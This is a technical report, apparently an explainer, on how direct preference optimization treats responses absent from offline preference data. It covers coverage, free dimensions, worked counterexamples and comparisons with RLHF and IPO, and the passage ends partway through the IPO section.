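# Coverage of offline preference data and what a model does on responses nobody labeled

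## What a preference dataset is and how DPO learns from it

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, then adjust a model that already follows instructions towards the kind of response people chose. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does this with a single supervised loss on a fixed set of comparisons. It needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training, so it takes much less computation than the reinforcement learning developers used before. DPO remains in use, and reports on two recent language models, *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), both describe a DPO stage.

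Any feasible set of comparisons contains only a tiny share of the responses a model could give, and DPO's loss involves only those responses. How the trained model treats other responses depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses the model will go on to produce.

### Prompts, responses and preference pairs

A prompt, written $x$, is the text a user sends. A response, written $y$, is the whole text the model returns. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the complete response. Theorists therefore treat the response as one choice from a finite but very long list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{249}$ strings of just 53 tokens, the length limit for summaries in an experiment by Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) in *The Importance of Online Data*.

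A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning on good examples.

Each preference pair comes from drawing two responses to a prompt and asking an annotator which is better. The pair is recorded as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) splits this process into distributions over prompts, responses and labels. Coverage depends mostly on the distribution over responses, which Song and colleagues write as $\mu$ and this report calls the data distribution. An unlabeled response is one that appears in no pair for its prompt.

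Theoretical work often assumes that $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same distribution, but in practice they have differed since the first DPO experiments. For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues used human judgments of summaries from a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations from an unknown model. No matching reference policy existed, so they fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-labeled dataset, pairs responses from two different models.

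The Olmo 3 developers build preference pairs to have a wide gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), their DPO stage includes 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and a far smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. Another 125,000 pairs are labeled by a GPT judge, and 10,000 come from multi-turn conversations. Nobody compares the two responses in the Qwen pairs, because the larger model's response is always labeled as chosen. Neither response comes from the model being trained, so that model might hardly ever write either one.

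### From labels to rewards

To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ for each response and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. A response is preferred with probability 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

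The Bradley-Terry model assumes more than that people rank responses consistently. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that reward differences must sum to zero around any triangle of responses. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so Bradley-Terry requires odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or about 94%. If people prefer A to C only 80% of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but no reward function reproduces all three percentages under the model. Most of the theory of coverage assumes Bradley-Terry anyway, which separates the effects of gaps in the data from the effects of faults in the preference model.

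Given a reward, the standard aim is the KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The policy should earn a high average reward without straying far from the reference, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The penalty is the reverse KL divergence,

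$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is a density ratio: the policy's probability of a response divided by the probability that the reference gives it. A ratio of 10 means that the trained model writes this response ten times as often as before. (Later sections also use density ratios with the data distribution in the denominator.)

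Reverse KL averages the log density ratio over the trained policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from that policy. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference policy's responses, so samples collected before training are enough. Song and colleagues base much of their comparison of training methods on this difference. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to a response that the reference never produces. Forward KL can remain finite in that case, but becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference does produce.

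### Training in two stages

Before DPO, developers pursued this objective by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its use for language models goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The first stage trains a reward model, a network that assigns a number to a prompt and response, so that the difference between two responses' numbers predicts which one the annotator preferred. In the second stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of responses whose score is high after subtracting a penalty of $\beta$ times their log density ratio. The reward model can be badly wrong about text unlike anything in its training pairs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting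 overoptimization, in which the estimated reward continues to rise while the true quality of the responses falls. RLHF does have the advantage of applying the reverse KL penalty to whatever the policy currently writes, including responses that no annotator compared.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and removes the second stage by algebra. For a fixed prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

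The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition into the objective and collecting terms gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response reweighted according to its reward. The reweighting can be large. At $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

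One cannot use this formula directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

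What remains contains no reward and no intractable sum. The final step puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and chooses its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed labels as likely as possible. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. For the $i$-th of $N$ labeled pairs, let $m_i$ be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The policy then predicts the observed label with probability $\sigma(m_i)$, and the DPO loss averages the negative logarithm of that probability:

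$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(m_i).$$

This is the loss for a reward model, except that the language model's own probabilities supply the reward. At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted preference on every pair is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards at $\beta=0.1$ differ by $0.1\times\log 4\approx 0.14$, and the predicted preference rises only to 53.5%. For it to reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by that same factor of 22,000, which for responses of 100 tokens is a relative shift of only about 10% per token.

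The loss depends on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses only through their ratio. As Wills and colleagues note, both responses can therefore become less likely while the loss decreases. For example, if the chosen response's probability falls to a half of what it was and the rejected one's to a quarter, the ratio of chosen to rejected doubles and the loss decreases.

### What the derivation assumes about unlabeled responses

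The formula for the reward in terms of the policy holds for every response to the prompt. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) states it "for every $(x,y)$" but then defines a loss that averages only over the dataset. This is possible because the constant $Z(x)$, the only term in the derivation that involves all the responses together, cancels when two responses are compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) writes the loss as a sum over all possible pairs, each weighted by the number of times it was labeled, so a pair that was never labeled contributes nothing, however wrong the implicit reward is there.

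Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference gives every response positive probability, then for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore loses no expressiveness, but the theorem doesn't establish which reward it will learn from a finite set of comparisons. Song and colleagues use this gap to dispute the common view that DPO and RLHF are equivalent. They argue that equivalence requires the implicit reward to equal the true reward on every response, whereas supervised learning can at best guarantee a small average error over the distribution that supplied the data. On responses the data don't cover, the loss alone constrains the policy very little.

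Gopalan and colleagues also object that the closed-form optimum assumes a policy class containing every possible distribution over responses, while a real network has far fewer parameters than there are responses. Because responses share parameters, training on one pair changes the probabilities of texts outside it. Gopalan and colleagues show that this can do harm even with unlimited data. Shared parameters are also the only way the model could learn anything specific from a comparison about a response nobody labeled.

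### Three ways for a response to lack data

The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. Coverage also depends on how likely those responses are, because a response can be in the support and still be so rare that it never appears in the data. A dataset covers a policy well when the responses the policy tends to produce are also reasonably likely under the data distribution, so that their density ratios (the policy's probability divided by the data distribution's) stay moderate. Coverage coefficients measure this. Data for a single response can be missing in quite different ways.

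When a response lies outside the reference policy's support, the reference gives it probability zero, so the denominator of the density ratio is zero and the implicit reward has no finite value. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses, the only label compares those two, and a third response has reference probability zero. A policy that gives the third response 90% probability can still minimize the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues rule this case out by assuming a reference that is positive everywhere, and Huang and colleagues do so by setting the DPO objective to minus infinity if the policy leaves the reference's support. Strictly speaking, the case never occurs with a neural language model, because the output layer gives every token a positive probability. It is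 best read as the limit of responses so improbable that sampling would almost never produce one.

Nearly all responses are within the reference model's support but were never sampled. If the reference writes an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts and the dataset contains two draws for that prompt, the answer has a 0.02% chance of appearing. Song and colleagues consider this the usual case, either because the data was collected beforehand or because the reference gives the response little probability. Such a response has a finite density ratio and a well-defined implicit reward, but it appears in no term of the loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO therefore has no explicit gradient that would make good responses more likely if they are missing from the comparisons.

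Labeling responses costs more than generating them, so a developer may have many responses but few labels. The pipeline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) picks two responses for each prompt and has a language model judge only that pair, which leaves the other candidates unlabeled. Even a response in a judged pair may have only one label, and single labels are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and favored the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the task, judging how a model uses its memory of a user, is unusually personal. If every judgment were an independent draw with the same odds, 68% agreement would correspond to an 80% chance of favoring the more popular response each time. A single label on such a pair records one response as preferred but doesn't show that judgments are split.

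## Why comparisons leave unlabeled responses unconstrained

For a prompt with one preference pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

with the prompt $x$ omitted for brevity. The second term never changes during training, so only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, and not their total. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, make the point by multiplying both probabilities by the same number $M$, which cancels out of the margin.

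Probabilities must sum to one, so if $M$ is below 1, any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. None of those responses appears in the loss, so the loss is the same whichever of them gain. A policy that moves the probability to an excellent answer has the same loss as one that moves it to gibberish. The argument also assumes that the policy can change the probabilities of different responses independently. Real networks can't quite do this, because responses share parameters, but that restriction comes from the network and not from the loss.

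*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same freedom geometrically. The best fit to a pair gives one equation for two unknown probabilities, so the solutions form a line. Along this line, the two probabilities can grow together until they sum to one, or shrink together to zero, without changing the loss.

A different loss function wouldn't help. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write the loss for a family of methods as the average of a convex function of the margin. A logistic function gives DPO, and a quadratic one gives IPO, a variant designed to keep the margin finite. The choice of function affects how large a margin is best within a pair, but no function of the margin can depend on a third response. Jiang and colleagues note that IPO has the same problem, and Song and colleagues prove that a version of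 their result against DPO also holds for IPO.

The reference policy enters the margin only through its probabilities for the two responses in the pair. The KL penalty in the original objective applies to every response the policy might write, but the DPO loss has no term that keeps the trained policy close to the reference on responses outside the pairs.

### Counting the free dimensions

When a prompt has several comparisons, we can use a graph to count how much freedom remains. Each possible response to the prompt is a point, and a line joins two points if annotators compared those responses. The points form connected components, which are groups linked by chains of comparisons. A response that nobody compared with anything is its own component.

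Within a component of $s$ responses, the comparisons can determine $s-1$ independent probability ratios. With $n$ responses in $k$ components, that makes $n-k$ ratios altogether. A policy over $n$ responses has $n-1$ free dimensions, because the probabilities must sum to one. Subtracting gives

$$(n-1)-(n-k)=k-1$$

dimensions that the loss leaves free. They correspond to the total probabilities of the $k$ components, which can take any positive values that sum to one.

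More labels reduce the number of components, $k$, only if they join components that were separate. A hundred more judgments on the same pair make the estimate of one ratio more precise but do not change $k$. Even labeled responses can lie in different components. If annotators compared A with B and D with E, the loss is the same whether A and B together have 1% of the probability or 99%. There are roughly $10^{249}$ strings of 53 tokens, and each comparison reduces the number of components by at most one.

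The count assumes that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry ratios within a component are finite. If we draw an arrow from winner to loser for each comparison, a unique finite estimate exists exactly when we can follow arrows from every item to every other. This is Ford's 1957 theorem, as stated in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022). *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a connected graph alone doesn't guarantee a unique finite estimate, and that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results of the comparisons.

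When labels are unanimous, the condition fails and $k-1$ can be an underestimate. Suppose A and C are compared only with B and always win. The graph is connected, but the loss approaches its lower limit as B's probability goes to zero, however the remaining probability is split between A and C.

### Three policies with the same loss

The smallest example with a free dimension has three responses. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. Annotators compared A with B four times and preferred A three times. Nobody compared C with anything, so there are two components, {A, B} and {C}, and one free dimension. Let $\beta=1$.

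The loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals the observed 75%, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1:

$$\frac{\pi(A)/0.5}{\pi(B)/0.3}=3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=3\times\frac{0.5}{0.3}=5.$$

This is the only condition. If C has probability $c$, then A has $5(1-c)/6$ and B has $(1-c)/6$, and $c$ can be anything from 0 to just under 1. The table gives three of these policies. Its last column is the KL-regularized objective from which DPO derives, calculated on the supposition that people really do prefer A to B 75% of the time and that C is exactly as good as B. (B and C then have reward 0, and A has reward $\log 3\approx 1.10$.)

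| A | B | C | DPO loss | Reverse KL | Objective if C is as good as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.562 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.562 | 1.57 | −1.56 |

The policy in the middle row is the best possible one under that assumption. The reference policy, with no training, would score 0.55. So the policies that minimize the DPO loss include both the best possible policy and one that is far worse than the reference policy.

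Each row would be optimal for some value of C's reward. The first would be optimal if C's reward were negative infinity. The last would be optimal if C's reward exceeded A's by 6.2, in which case people would choose C over A 99.8% of the time. No number of comparisons between A and B can distinguish between these cases, but a few comparisons involving C could. If annotators also compared B with C four times and split two to two, the best fit would keep B and C in their original ratio of 3 to 2, and C's probability would have to be 0.10.

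### Where training takes the probability

Training starts from the reference policy and follows gradients, which can determine which minimizer it reaches. The simplest model has one adjustable score for each response and makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Each gradient step raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, leaving C's unchanged. Starting from the reference, training ends with A at 0.70, B at 0.14 and C at 0.16. This is the optimal policy if C's reward is halfway between A's and B's. Nothing in the data supports that assumption, though the result looks sensible. Another optimizer or parametrization of the policy could stop at a different point on the line.

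In experiments, unlabeled responses often gain probability. Xu and colleagues built a task with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt had one known best response. They trained small neural networks on preference pairs that covered only some of the prompt-response combinations. DPO raised the probability of some unlabeled responses above the reference model's, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model trained on the same pairs also overvalued some unlabeled responses, but PPO still gave them low probability and found the best policy.

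Song and colleagues ran an experiment in which responses shared no features. They drew rewards for 500 responses at random between −10 and 10, and sampled 10,000 labeled pairs from the first 250. As DPO training went on, the average probability of the other 250 rose, though their rewards were no better on average. The simple model above can't produce this rise. With equal starting scores and plain gradient steps, the labeled responses' scores keep the same sum while they spread apart. This can only increase the sum of their exponentials, which lowers the probabilities of the unlabeled responses. The rise must therefore depend on some other feature of the training, perhaps an optimizer that rescales the steps for each score separately, which is another reason not to expect the loss to determine the outcome.

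Two experiments followed probabilities during DPO training more directly. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), a response that was outside the preference pairs but already had high probability after supervised fine-tuning became even more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses declined steadily, so the total probability of other responses rose. The paper attributes this shift partly to the form of the loss, as well as to training on a fixed dataset, the cause Xu and colleagues give.

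For long texts, this second measurement shows only a small part of what can happen. A response of 53 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-16}$. Almost all of the probability is therefore on unlabeled responses before training begins, and a pair of such long responses has almost no probability to lose. Users are affected by how probability moves among the unlabeled responses, which make up nearly all of the $k$ components, and the labeled pair's total probability doesn't show that movement.

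Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues report results that fit this picture. They trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Among the DPO models, accuracy at predicting which response people preferred had little or no correlation with how often the model's own summaries won. When the KL constraint was weak, most models did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The researchers attribute this decline to the under-constrained optimization problem. Little or no correlation is what one would expect if policies with similar losses can write very different text, though it doesn't prove their explanation.

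### Proofs with a third response

The construction by Xu and colleagues is part of a theorem comparing DPO with two-stage training, which fits a reward model to the data and then uses PPO to maximize the KL-regularized objective. By this theorem, every policy PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimize it.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. For any reward function that fits the comparisons as well as possible, the optimal policy's implicit reward equals that function up to a constant, so the policy fits the comparisons equally well. DPO therefore does not avoid reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward model. If PPO can reach a bad policy by exploiting such an error, that policy also minimizes the DPO loss.

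The second half rests on the three-response example from the previous section, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and one label that prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Write $a$ and $b$ for the trained policy's probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The DPO loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

which is lowest at $b=0$ for every positive $a$. The policy $(0.1,\,0,\,0.9)$ therefore minimizes it. PPO's optimal policy multiplies reference probabilities by a positive factor, so it can never give $y_3$ anything, and Xu and colleagues list $(1,0,0)$ as its answer.

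Song and colleagues raise two objections to this construction. It relies on a label that always comes out the same way, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. And it lets the implicit reward be wrong by an arbitrary amount. A critic could reply that DPO fails here only because learning failed first. Their Proposition 4.1 therefore assumes bounded true rewards, labels with ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, and an implicit reward that is nearly correct wherever there is data:

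$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ includes the normalizing term that DPO usually cancels, so the assumption covers the level of the rewards as well as their differences. Comparisons can't determine the level, which makes the assumption more favorable to DPO than any preference dataset could justify.

The counterexample again has a reference that covers only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy, which gives $y_3$ zero, and consider a policy whose implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on both covered responses. Its mean squared error is exactly $\varepsilon$, so it satisfies the assumption. Converting rewards back to probabilities gives

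$$\pi(y_1)=e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}\,\pi^*(y_1),\qquad \pi(y_2)=e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}\,\pi^*(y_2).$$

Since $\pi^*(y_1)+\pi^*(y_2)=1$, the remaining probability has to go to the third response:

$$\pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}>0.$$

The policy puts probability on $y_3$, where the reference policy puts none, so the reverse KL is infinite and the KL-regularized objective is minus infinity. The policy still predicts every preference perfectly, because the errors on the two responses in the pair are equal and cancel. These equal errors amount to the same multiplication by $M$ as before, with $M=e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$.

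How often the policy produces $y_3$ depends on $\beta$ and on how far off the implicit rewards are. If both are too low by 0.1, $y_3$ receives 9.5% of the probability at $\beta=1$ but 63% at $\beta=0.1$. If they are too low by only 0.001, $y_3$ receives 1% at $\beta=0.1$. The objective is still minus infinity because it involves dividing by zero, so it can be minus infinity even for a policy that almost always behaves well. However, $y_3$'s share is kept small only if the absolute values of the rewards are nearly right, and comparisons can establish only the differences between them. If we assume only that those differences are right, $y_3$ can have any share below 1.

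*Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a similar case with three responses, in which the pairs come from the model's own starting distribution and there is no estimation error. People slightly prefer the first response to the second and strongly prefer both to the third. A policy can rank the first two correctly and still put most of its probability on the third. So collecting pairs from the right model and having unlimited labels don't remove the problem, even together.

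### Responses the reference can produce but nobody sampled

All three counterexamples use a response that the reference never produces. One objection is that Huang and colleagues exclude policies outside the reference's support by definition, and that neural language models give no text a probability of exactly zero.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects on different grounds. It argues that DPO's learning process keeps an unlabeled response at zero probability if the reference model gave it zero, and that Xu and colleagues were wrong to say DPO doesn't guarantee this. But Xu and colleagues describe which policies minimize the loss, while the paper's theorem concerns which policies training can reach. Training may well avoid some of the policies that minimize the loss.

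None of this affects the example with A, B and C. The reference gives C a probability of 0.2, so the policy with C at 0.994 stays within the support, and every quantity in the table is finite. Reverse KL can't be infinite here because it can't exceed the log of one over the smallest reference probability, which is $\log 5\approx 1.61$. For a text of 53 tokens with an average probability of one half each, the corresponding value is about 37, which isn't much of a safeguard.

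Song and colleagues also give a case within the support, where an average over the reference's responses can miss the problem because it gives almost no weight to the response that determines the outcome. Suppose the reference writes some response with probability $1/n^4$, and the implicit reward is too high by $n$ on that response and exactly right on all others. The mean squared error is $n^2\times 1/n^4=1/n^2$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Take $n=20$ and $\beta=1$, and let all the true rewards be equal. The reference writes the response once in 160,000 attempts, and the mean squared error is only 0.0025. But converting rewards to probabilities multiplies the response's weight by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so the trained policy writes it 99.97% of the time. At $n=10$ the mean squared error is four times as large, yet the trained policy writes the response only 69% of the time.

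Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, reach a similar conclusion for complete datasets. They assume a reference policy that gives every response positive probability, pairs that share no responses, one label per pair and a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum as the policy approaches any policy that gives the rejected responses no probability and each chosen response some probability, however little. Such a policy can give nearly all its probability to responses that never appear in the training set. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach but doesn't change the limit. The rejected responses fall all the way to zero because the labels are unanimous, but the unlabeled responses are unconstrained even when labels are split, as C is in the three-to-one example.

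### Comparing every pair

If annotators compared every pair of responses often enough, the graph would have a single component and no dimension would remain free. DPO's loss would then determine every ratio and, because the probabilities sum to one, every absolute probability, so only one policy would fit. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) works from such a population loss, an average over all the pairs the data distribution could produce. It shows that this loss has the same gradient as one with separate terms for individual responses. Part of that second loss is a regularizer that doesn't need preference labels, unlike the rest, so a developer could apply it to unlabeled responses. The paper describes the population loss itself as impractical.

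The problem arises when the population is replaced by a finite sample. A dataset with $N$ pairs for a prompt includes at most $2N$ different responses, and every other response remains a component by itself. Connecting all $n$ possible responses takes at least $n-1$ comparisons, which is far too many to collect unless the responses are very short. If the data distribution gives every pair positive probability, the population loss has a unique minimizer. But developers minimize the loss on a dataset, and that loss has no term for a pair with probability $10^{-30}$, because such a pair will not appear in any real dataset.

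A response can be connected to the others and still have a poorly estimated reward. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), the error depends roughly on how efficiently information travels through the graph. In the example, the estimated difference between A and B is $\log 3\approx 1.10$, and the standard formula gives it a standard error of about 1.15, which is only a rough figure because there are just four labels. If a chain of ten such links, each with four labels and the same standard error, connected two responses, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3.7. At $\beta=1$, an error of that size changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 40.

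### What a separate reward model changes

A reward model trained on the same comparisons is just as unconstrained on unlabeled responses. In the example, training sets A's reward 1.10 above B's but doesn't constrain C's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and trace misjudged rewards to the dataset's narrow coverage. Song and colleagues add that their counterexample would also work against RLHF if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited reward. The case for two-stage training therefore has to rest on what happens after the reward model scores unlabeled responses.

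Once the reward function is given, the KL-regularized objective has exactly one best policy. The second stage penalizes whatever the policy writes, so it penalizes a drift towards C. At a probability of 0.994, every occurrence of C incurs a penalty of $\log(0.994/0.2)\approx1.6$, and the policy will drift that far only if the reward model scores C highly enough to offset it. DPO doesn't penalize the drift because it never evaluates C.

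The reward model's output also has limits. Developers commonly clip or normalize rewards, and Song and colleagues assume that no learned reward exceeds some number $R'$ in absolute value. The optimal policy's log density ratio is $\hat r(y)/\beta-\log Z$, and $\log Z$ is at least the reference policy's average of $\hat r/\beta$, by Jensen's inequality. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

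The inequality holds no matter how wrong the reward model is about unlabeled responses, and guarantees about RLHF with incomplete data start from it. DPO has no equivalent, because its implicit reward is a log density ratio, which has no natural upper limit. Clipping the implicit reward of C would require computing the policy's probability for C, and the DPO loss doesn't include that probability.

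In the example, suppose the reward model's outputs lie between −1 and 1. The optimal policy gives C its highest probability, 0.45, when the rewards are 1 for C, 0.10 for A and −1 for B. When C's reward is as low as possible relative to the others, its probability is 0.04. Without the bound, the same comparisons allowed C any probability between 0 and 1.

How much bounding the rewards helps depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the same bounded rewards allow C's probability to be anywhere from practically zero to 0.9997. The limit on reverse KL rises from 2 to 20, far above 1.61, the maximum possible in this example. With a small $\beta$, bounded rewards give little protection by themselves, and the outcome depends on how accurate the reward model's estimate for C is.

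The KL penalty doesn't supply that knowledge either. Among policies that make A five times as likely as B, the closest to the reference in reverse KL gives C a probability of 0.217, with a divergence of 0.08. This policy is optimal only if C's reward equals the average reward of A and B, weighted five to one. Choosing it assumes this about C's reward, which is reasonable when one knows nothing about C. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly notes that if no chain of shared models or tests connected two groups of results on an AI agent leaderboard, regularization would make the estimates more stable but provide no evidence about how the groups compare.

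## Near-deterministic preferences and the IPO argument

DPO determines the ratio between two responses that annotators compared, but when every label on the pair favors the same response, the best-fitting ratio is infinite, whatever the value of $\beta$. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) traced this to the way DPO turns preferences into rewards. They proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps the ratio finite.

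### A general objective for preferences

Azar and colleagues begin with an objective stated in preferences instead of rewards. Let $p^*(y\succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $\Psi$ be any non-decreasing function of that probability. Their objective, $\Psi$PO, is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

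with the prompt omitted. The policy writes $y$, the data distribution $\mu$ supplies an opponent $y'$, and the policy earns $\Psi$ of the probability that people prefer its response. This has the form of the KL-regularized objective behind RLHF, with the average

$$g(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\big]$$

in place of the reward. The same algebra therefore gives the optimal policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(g(y)/\beta)$.

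Suppose $\Psi$ is the log-odds function, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ are $r^*(y)-r^*(y')$, so $g(y)$ is the reward of $y$ minus the average reward under $\mu$. That average is the same for every $y$, so it cancels when we normalize the probabilities, and $\Psi$PO has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

The log-odds function has no upper limit, and it rises steeply near 1. An increase in preference from 50% to 90% adds 2.20 to the log-odds. An increase from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, although it means that only nine more people in a thousand agree. For two responses, where people prefer the first with probability $p$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by

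$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

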